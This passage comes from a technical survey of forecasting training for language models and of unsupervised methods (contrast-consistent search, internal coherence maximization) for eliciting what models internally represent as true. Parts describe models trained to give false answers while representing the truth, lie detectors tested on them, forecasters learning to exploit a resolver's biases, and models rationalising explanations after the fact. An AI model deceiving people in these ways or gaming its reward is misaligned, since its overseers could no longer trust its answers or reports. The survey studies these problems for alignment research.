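instead of q. If a model gives the four forecasts in the table equally often, σ₁ is 0.57 and σ₀ is 0.77, so a true chance of 0.70 becomes a target of 0.76. If the model already leans high and gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 equally often, the target rises to about 0.95. Overconfidence then feeds on itself, even though the scoring rule is proper.

Ye and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed only in whether training used this division. For the pair trained with the log score, the average squared error was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two models picked the right outcome about equally often, so the division had mainly made the probabilities less accurate. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would not have shown this.

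### What the January experiment found

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting website Metaculus. The Brier score below is the squared error, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

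| Test and model | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions: 32B before training | −0.717 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| News questions: 32B after training | −0.598 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| News questions: 235B, untrained on forecasts | −0.714 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Metaculus: 32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus: 32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
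| Metaculus: 235B, untrained on forecasts | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

On every measure, the trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Asking the untrained 32B model seven times and taking the median gave much smaller gains than training did, and made some scores worse.

The untrained 32B model was a low starting point, however. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a log score of −0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, and the model's log score was below −0.693 on both tests. In a later test set that the company built in the same way, 28.5% of the questions ended in "yes". If the share was similar among the January news questions, a forecaster who knew only that share and always answered 0.285 would have had a log score of −0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204, almost the same as the trained model.

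The Metaculus result is harder to explain this way. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of "yes" outcomes on that site at about 30%. At that rate, always answering 0.3 would give a log score of about −0.611 and a Brier score of about 0.210, both clearly worse than the trained model's. So the model probably learned something about individual events, but much of the gain may come from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high. Bosse and colleagues found this tendency in five set-ups with untrained models, where the average forecasts were between 0.37 and 0.42 but only 29% of the events happened.

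### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) compared five strictly proper scoring rules as training rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions for 200 steps under each rule, then tested it on 965 others. The questions concerned events 7 to 90 days ahead.

All five rules have the same best answer, but they differ in how strongly they push the model towards it. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 0.05 to 0.10 improves the log score by 0.69 and the quadratic score by 0.09, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 improves them by 0.10 and 0.05. The log rule puts far more weight on confident mistakes than the quadratic rule does. The two "beta" rules let the designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors at low probabilities,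 and Beta(8,8) to those near 0.5.

In the table, *ranking* is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
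| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and quadratic runs with three random starting points each, the two rules had the same average ranking measure, and the logarithmic rule had a slightly better Brier score. The difference in length also complicates the comparison because the models did not all use the same amount of computation.

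A statistical breakdown of the errors was more stable. It estimates how much of the improvement comes from less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less random noise and more use of relevant information. Measured as a share of the untrained model's Brier score, the log-trained model's gains were 6.1% from less bias, 2.6% from less noise and 1.3% from better information. The quadratic-trained model's gains were 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%. In the repeated runs, quadratic training again gained more than log training from better information and less from reduced noise.

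Reduced bias was the largest gain under both rules, which fits the suspicion about the January results. Much of the training seems to teach the model how often things happen, which is true and useful knowledge but more modest than predicting particular events.

The guarantee is weaker for very rare events. Both of the company's experiments limit forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, because the log score would otherwise allow unlimited losses. A forecast of one in a million therefore gets the same score as a forecast of one in a thousand, so training cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

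### Several forecasts of the same event

Foresight Learning gives the model news and has it make one forecast per event. AlphaBet, which Ye and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model to search for evidence itself and to forecast the same event on several dates. On each date, the model can find only articles published by then. AlphaBet scores every forecast against the eventual outcome, using the quadratic rule.

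Forecasts made on several dates can be scored against a single outcome because the scoring rule is proper on each date separately. The model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that the evidence available on that date supports. That may be 0.4 in March, when there is little evidence, and 0.8 in May, when there is more. But the forecasts share one outcome, so a surprising result pushes all of them in the same direction, and four dates provide less information than four independent events.

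The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, using 3,965 combinations of event and date. On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, the model's average squared error fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on only one date per event reduced it to 0.668. The advantage of training on several dates was greatest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, and shrank to 0.017 in the last three days. The trained model's log score was still about 0.40 worse than that of the market's prices, compared with 0.73 worse before training.

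Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to different models to find out what had improved. Articles that the trained model had collected lowered every model's error, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. When neither had any articles, it was still 0.035 lower. Over half of the improvement in reporting was therefore present without any evidence to interpret, so better default probabilities probably explain a good part of it here too.

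### The resolver's mistakes

In Foresight Learning, the record is the resolver's verdict. Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's errors only add noise, because it never receives the forecasts. This rules out one kind of cheating, in which the answerer sways the resolver with its answer. But both receive the question, so if the resolver tends to get certain kinds of question wrong, the answerer can learn which kinds.

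Bosse and colleagues measured such errors in a stronger system. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 used when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been void. They estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. The rate for a single copy of the older Gemini-2.5-Flash could well be higher, although discarding doubtful cases may have lowered it.

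An occasional misreading that is equally likely on any question is mere noise, which a fixed correction can cancel on average if the error rates are known. But Bosse and colleagues also describe errors that follow a pattern:

- **Silence read as "no".** One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini copies got it wrong because they found no reports of such additions and did not check the list.
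- **Search snippets taken at face value.** The three Gemini copies would not have declared a single question void. They often accepted a snippet without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.
- **The wrong version of a page.** For a question about grant awards within a certain period, Gemini looked at the current website and relied on its "last updated" date, while Opus could find archived copies from the period.

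Voting does not remove these errors if the models tend to make the same ones. The fourth model received only the 131 questions on which the others disagreed, so any mistake they all made went undetected.

Suppose the resolver misses 30% of real additions to obscure official lists but never records one that didn't happen. If an addition has a 40% chance, the record will show "yes" only 28% of the time. An answerer that recognises this kind of question will score better by saying 0.28 than 0.40. If the same resolver also labels the test questions, as it did for the 500 news questions, this distortion will appear as better calibration in the test results. Questions from outside the pipeline are therefore a more valuable check.

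Discarding unclear cases creates a different problem. It removes some wrong labels, but it also changes which events the model learns from. Suppose an event has a 30% chance. If it happens, the press reports it clearly 90% of the time, but if it does not, the resolver can confirm this only 60% of the time. The share of "yes" among the remaining cases is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

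The score now rewards a forecast of 0.39, even if every remaining label is correct. If non-events were easier to confirm than events, the distortion would be in the opposite direction. People could estimate its size by researching a random sample of the discarded questions, but this is slow. Bosse and colleagues report an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI.

### When the future leaks into the past

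Training on past events works only if the model has no information about the outcomes. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this information can leak. It may be in the material the model receives, or already in the model's parameters from its original training.

A model's training data can reveal the answer to a forecasting question even if it doesn't contain the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how this can happen through text written between the forecast date and the end of the model's original training. For example, a model asked to forecast a January election may have been trained on an article from March that mentions the new president in passing.

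Searching for news adds another risk, because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested three language models on 2,769 forecasts about past events and found substantial leakage both when the models answered from memory and when they searched without a filter.

Leakage makes a model look better than it is in an evaluation, and in training it also changes what the model learns, because remembering an outcome earns a higher reward than weighing the evidence. A model trained this way may become confident on past questions and stay confident on future ones, whose outcomes it can't remember.

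Turtel and colleagues use only events that ended after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Ye and colleagues are stricter, using only training events that came after the public release of GLM-4.5-Air, so the released model cannot have been trained on news of them. Neither precaution prevents the questions themselves from leaking information. If the program that writes them has information about what happened later, its choice of topic or threshold may hint at the outcome.

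These precautions bring back some of the delay that Foresight Learning was meant to avoid. Developers can use only events from after the model's knowledge ends, often a span of only a few months. An older model would allow a longer period but would be less capable. Such a short period may also be unusual. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a recession.

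They suggest two ways to use older events. One is to ask about comparisons that models rarely remember, such as which of two research ideas later performed better. The other is to write fictional news in which an event turned out differently, so the model has to rely on the articles it is given. It is not yet clear whether practice on such questions improves ordinary forecasting.

Models can also be trained on events that are still undecided. Xu and colleagues describe FutureWorld, a system in which a model researches current questions and receives its reward once they are resolved. The model cannot have memorized the outcomes, but the reward arrives late. If people read and act on the forecasts in the meantime, self-confirming predictions become possible again.

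### Good outcomes and bad reasons

GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so a forecast of 0.9 can be rewarded whether the reasoning behind it was careful or foolish. It is hard to reach the right answer in mathematics without sound steps, as Lee and colleagues note, but a forecasting model only has to lean towards the outcome that happens to occur.

Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to *rationalise*, or write explanations that fit the recorded result instead of following the evidence available at the time. They describe this as a possible effect, and how common it is remains unknown. They also cite research on the internal activity of language models which found that many forecasts are largely fixed before the model writes any reasoning. The written argument may then have little to do with how the model reached its forecast, so a good forecasting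 record does not prove that the explanations are honest.

One proposed remedy is to score a forecast against how often the answer was "yes" in a group of similar cases. This removes much of the luck, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. Lee and colleagues suggest having another model grade the reasoning, or asking related questions whose answers should be consistent. But a persuasive argument can fool a model that grades reasoning, so the reward would again depend partly on approval.

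A separate program might also correct the probabilities without any training of the forecaster. Xu and colleagues report that such a program, which learns from past outcomes how to adjust a model's forecasts, outperformed models trained specifically for forecasting. They call for a comparison with equal data and computing power. If Foresight Learning helps mostly by improving calibration, such a program might provide that benefit without rewarding bad reasons.

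### Questions that resolve late or never

Every result so far concerns questions that someone could settle within about three months. Some of what the models learned, such as how to weigh conflicting sources or when to admit uncertainty, may carry over to other questions. The improvement on Metaculus shows that the training can help with questions written by other people, but those questions also had clear outcomes.

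A habit learned from short-term questions can mislead over longer periods. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always ended in "no", so "no" is a good default for such questions. But an event with a 1% chance of happening each month has a 3% chance within three months and a 97% chance within 30 years. A model that has learned to predict "no" could be well calibrated on every test available today and still be badly wrong in its forecasts for 2056.

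Developers cannot simply use old 30-year questions for practice. They would need a capable model that knows nothing about the last 30 years.

Lee and colleagues propose scoring an early forecast against a later one. Suppose a rocket has a test in February and a launch in March. The test has a 60% chance of success. The launch then has an 80% chance of succeeding after a good test and a 30% chance after a bad one. In December, the right forecast for the launch is

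0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

A well-calibrated forecaster will give 0.8 or 0.3 after the test, and these numbers also average 0.60. The December forecaster can therefore learn from the February forecast without waiting for the launch. Similarly, a forecaster answering a question about 2056 could learn from a forecast made in 2030. But if the later forecaster is always 0.10 too high, the earlier one learns to give 0.70. The outcome of a launch soon exposes this error, but on a question about 2056 it could pass from one forecast to the next for decades.

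Lee and colleagues propose extending the method to questions without a clear outcome, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. The label would be the judgment of a model with access to later information. That judgment may be better informed than an earlier one, but no event would confirm or refute it, so the model being trained would learn to predict the labeling model's judgment.

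A similar gap exists for questions with definite answers that never become public. Suppose people ask whether a minister took a bribe. As with the flood report, a model that predicts the truth and one that predicts the public record get the same scores if the press uncovers every bribe in the training questions. Their answers differ on undiscovered bribes, which no resolver can label.

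## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth in the consistency of yes and no

A language model may internally represent the right answer to a question even when nobody can label it, because information about what is true helps the model predict text. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a model to report what it already represents, without using outside labels. The first widely studied attempt was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

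CCS searches a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a text, for something that behaves like truth. It leaves the model unchanged and ignores its answers. The search relies on the rule that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to satisfy this rule.

### From a question to a probability

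1. Write each question with both answers: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". Without this step, it would be enough to detect which word the text ends with.
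4. Train a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be its output for the "yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "no" version. Each is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

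The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, penalises a pair unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
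| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. By this rule, the top row means that cats are mammals and the row below it means that they are not, yet both rows have the same loss. Reversing the sign of all the probe's weights turns every p into 1 − p, so a consistent probe that gets every answer right can be turned into one that gets every answer wrong with the same loss.

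Training can therefore sort questions into two groups but cannot determine which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test labels and kept the more accurate one, so the reported accuracy could never fall below 50%. They also described a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "or" therefore gives a true statement, and joining them with "and" gives a false one, so the group each joined statement falls into reveals which group is which. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

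Labels also entered the original experiments in a less obvious way. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training dataset had a balanced mix of right answers, and that CCS can fail without one. For example, if the right answer to every question were "yes", all the "yes" texts would be true and all the "no" texts false. Subtracting the two averages would then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "yes" and "no".

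### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, adjusted so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% |
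| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

The advantage of contrast-consistent search over adjusted prompting varied a lot by model. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa.

The team also tested whether CCS stays accurate when a model's answers get worse. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that CCS is robust. None of the other models lost as much as three points, so they barely tested it. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the absurd ones may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate falsehoods. And when CCS used activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that writes the answer,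 its accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Even 50% accuracy turned out to be the wrong baseline. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) tested untrained probes with random weights, choosing only the sign. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75%. One of the researchers who developed CCS replied that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in the best cases, still removes four fifths of the errors.

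Roger also measured the loss on questions outside the training set. A probe that gives 0.4 to every text has a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often rated both versions of a question true, or both false. Averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ still tended to give the right answer, because the probe usually gave the correct version the higher probability. So the probes could be accurate without being consistent, even though the method is supposed to find truth through consistency.

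### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection with truth. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. Let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

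No probe can have a lower loss, and this one answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

In their second theorem, they take any probe and any list of desired answers, and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the list. The loss stays the same if the confidence term treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0, as it does in the corrected formula but not in the original. So for any truthful probe and any other set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

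The proofs allow the probe to be any function of the text. A real CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, and it can reproduce h only if the activations contain a suitable direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a real model contains such a probe or that training would find it. The theorems do show that a low loss is not, by itself, evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because of the model, the wording of the questions or the training algorithm.

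Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word every time.

This may seem impossible, since both versions of a review contain the same added word and the probe has to give them opposite outputs. But a model can also represent combinations of features, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). A probe could use this one:

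| Added word | Answer in the text | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

The probe assigns a probability of 1 to one text in each pair and 0 to the other, so the loss is zero, and the probe classifies every Banana review as positive. Subtracting the averages in step 3 does not remove the combination, because it is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones.

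In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another prompt showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, then presented a new text without her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, although they did well on other topics.

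Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe for the film reviews may only detect whether two words match, which is a simpler explanation than CCS having found Alice's beliefs. Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. The effect also varied between models. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes clearly followed it. Probes trained with labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the models contained information about the right answer, but CCS often picked out something else.

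### What the consistency term contributes

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B without one term of the loss. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over 30 random starts.

| Terms in the loss | Film reviews | Product reviews | Statements about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| Confidence only | 81% | 94% | 98% |
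| Consistency only | 60% | 67% | 70% |

The consistency term, which gave the method its name, does little. A probe can satisfy it along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, because it then gives every text about 0.5 and the two outputs add up to one. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions with a lot of variation. Since the two texts in a contrast pair differ in little besides which of them is true, these directions are often related to truth. Burns and colleagues found that taking the direction in which the pair differences vary most, with no consistency term, gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

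The success of CCS therefore seems to depend mostly on careful construction of the pairs. CCS fails when the pairs also differ in some other *salient feature*, a property that the model represents strongly, whether or not it relates to truth. On two harder datasets, about textual inference and cause and effect, CCS averaged between 48% and 59% accuracy, depending on the dataset and on which token the probe used. Schouten and Bloem found that the pairs in datasets of this kind do not isolate a single feature. They propose measuring consistency relative to the amount of variation in each direction. This gives similar accuracy to CCS and removes the dependence on random starting weights, but it still needs pairs that isolate the right feature.

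### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two activations of each pair, which should cancel out truth, since one text is true and the other false, but keep the information about "Banana" or "Shed". They then used an algorithm to group pairs with similar averages into clusters, and applied step 3 separately within each cluster. Among the Banana reviews, the combination in the table above is always 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so subtracting the averages in step 3 removes it. The difference between true and false remains because some Banana reviews are positive and others negative.

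| Test on the model Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with clustering | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Factual claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Clustering helped a great deal with the planted distractions but not with the wording of the prompt. In the last row, the prompt attributes the answers to a careful professor, which raised accuracy by about ten points although the facts were the same. If the method had found the model's own knowledge, its accuracy should not depend on whether the prompt mentions a professor.

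Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had a weaker effect than the original critique reported. On Mistral-7B, only a few probes tracked Alice's opinion, and the team could not reproduce the company experiment on any of three models. But in 2026, Canavan and colleagues used stress tests to show that salient features remain a problem for newer unsupervised methods.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

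In 2022 no standard test used models that give false answers while representing the true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 96 such models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one dataset, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

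The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The results below give the share of that gap that each probe recovered.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
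|---|---|---|
| Best probe trained with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

CCS did recover some right answers that the models got wrong, as Burns and his co-authors had hoped. But the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can train on questions nobody can label, and CCS did much worse when trained that way. Perhaps the probe learned to detect the names "Alice" and "Bob" instead of truth, as it had with "Banana" and "Shed". Even the 15% depended on some labels, which Mallen and colleagues used to choose the sign. CCS was also fragile. In a test on Mistral-7B, mixing at least ten phrasings of each question reduced its share from 67% to about zero.

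Contrast-consistent search did have one advantage over probes trained with labels: it rarely learned to predict the model's false output. The labeled probes sometimes did, especially in the later layers, because the right answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that this ambiguity can be exact: a probe trained only where a model gives the prescribed answer cannot distinguish that answer from the truth, and testing it on similar data does not reveal which one it has learned.

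The Bob models are also a fairly easy test. Each had to answer truthfully for Alice, which favored keeping a representation of the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to give answers that contradict the beliefs in their written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

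### What negation leaves undecided

Consistency under negation excludes some features. The length of a review, for example, is almost the same in both versions, so it cannot satisfy the loss unless combined with the answer. But many features change with the answer just as truth does, including what Alice would reply and what most people believe. The human simulator from the vault example would also pass the consistency test, since a person who believes the diamond is still there also rejects the claim that it is gone.

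Adding more logical rules, such as those for "and" and "or", would probably expose a probe that detects "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would expose one that tracks someone else's beliefs, because a coherent person's beliefs follow the same rules. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. His critics expect many, since predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

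Roger found at least 20 probes, each at right angles to all the others, with similar accuracy. Removing the direction that CCS had found in UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of a newly trained probe only from 92% to 91%. The author who replied to him noted that all 20 might sort statements into the same two groups, in which case any of them would do. That is a fair answer for questions on which the probes agree. But choosing between probes that disagree requires knowing the right answer to at least some of the disputed questions, and CCS was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

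In *Discussion*, Kenton reports a poll of five of the critique's authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly helpful for aligning AI, but only 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

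## Internal coherence maximization: a model labels its own training data

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) requires the labels of a whole dataset to fit together so well that a model can predict each one from the rest. This is a stricter test than contrast-consistent search, which requires only that a model's "yes" and "no" agree with each other, as they do for many features besides truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The lead author, Jiaxin Wen, had also led the 2024 experiments on approval and correctness.

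The method starts from a *pretrained* model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training. It labels a set of claims using only the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False", not the model's activations. Developers then train the model on its own labels, or put those labels into a prompt as worked examples.

### Scoring a set of labels

Each item consists of a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this claim is", which the model completes. Let xᵢ be a claim and yᵢ its label. The score of a complete set of labels is

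U = αP − I, where P = Σ ln Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

To compute one term of P, software puts the other labelled claims into the prompt and reads off the probability the model gives to yᵢ. P is zero if the model is certain of every label, and becomes more negative as the labels become harder to predict. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "True". α sets the balance between P and I. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

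They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. For simplicity, all four labels in a row are equally predictable.

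| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | I | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row scores badly because no single idea connects its labels, which mark both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless. The second row follows one idea, since it marks the more harmful act every time. It scores lower than the first row because the claims contain the word "harmless", and a model trained on a lot of text predicts "True" after the claim that honesty is harmless. ICM can choose between a labelling and its opposite because it uses the ordinary meaning of the words, whereas contrast-consistent search has no way to choose between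 them.

The last row has the highest score, although it contains two contradictions. (I is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders.) Identical labels are so easy to predict that they gain 10.8 points over the sensible labelling and lose only 4 for the contradictions. Wen and colleagues similarly found in practice that maximising U still left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

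### Searching for a good set

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM therefore builds up its labels step by step:

1. Pick eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim. The search strongly prefers unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones, but it can also return to a labelled claim and correct an early mistake.
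3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Work out the change in the score, Δ. If the score has risen, keep the new labels. If not, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T).

The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls to about 1.8 by step 100. A change that lowers the score by 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and a 6% chance by step 100. Early on, the search can escape a poor set of labels even if the score must first get worse. For a similar reason, the search repairs contradictions before it scores a change. Otherwise, a correct label might be rejected only because it contradicts a wrong one assigned earlier.

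Starting with eight labels is a compromise between labeling no claims and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task, and its labels were close to random. When every claim started with a label, whether random or the model's own first guess, the search often got stuck. On one dataset, starting with eight labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

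### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. The models had to check solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spot common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Each column of the table except the last shows a model's accuracy after training or prompting with labels from a different source. The last column shows the accuracy of a contrast-consistent probe, using whichever of its two directions is more accurate.

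| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

On three of the tasks, the model's own labels were almost as useful as *golden labels*, the reference labels that users of a dataset treat as correct. On the Alpaca task, the model's labels did better than the training set's labels, each of which came from a single crowd worker. But the Alpaca test labels were majority votes among four people, so the higher score means the model had become better at predicting a shared human preference, which is not the same as the truth.

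The gender task was meant to represent work that models do better than people. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% on training examples. A model trained on their labels did worse than one trained on labels it had generated itself. Although people are weak supervisors here, reliable answers exist because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the models were simply insensitive to errors in their training labels. They added random errors to correct labels until these were as accurate as the ICM labels. Models trained on these labels did clearly worse. The researchers suspect that ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where they are wrong. This helped on these tasks, but it also means that the errors in ICM labels are not random. If a model misunderstands a concept, its labels are likely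 to be consistently wrong in the same direction.

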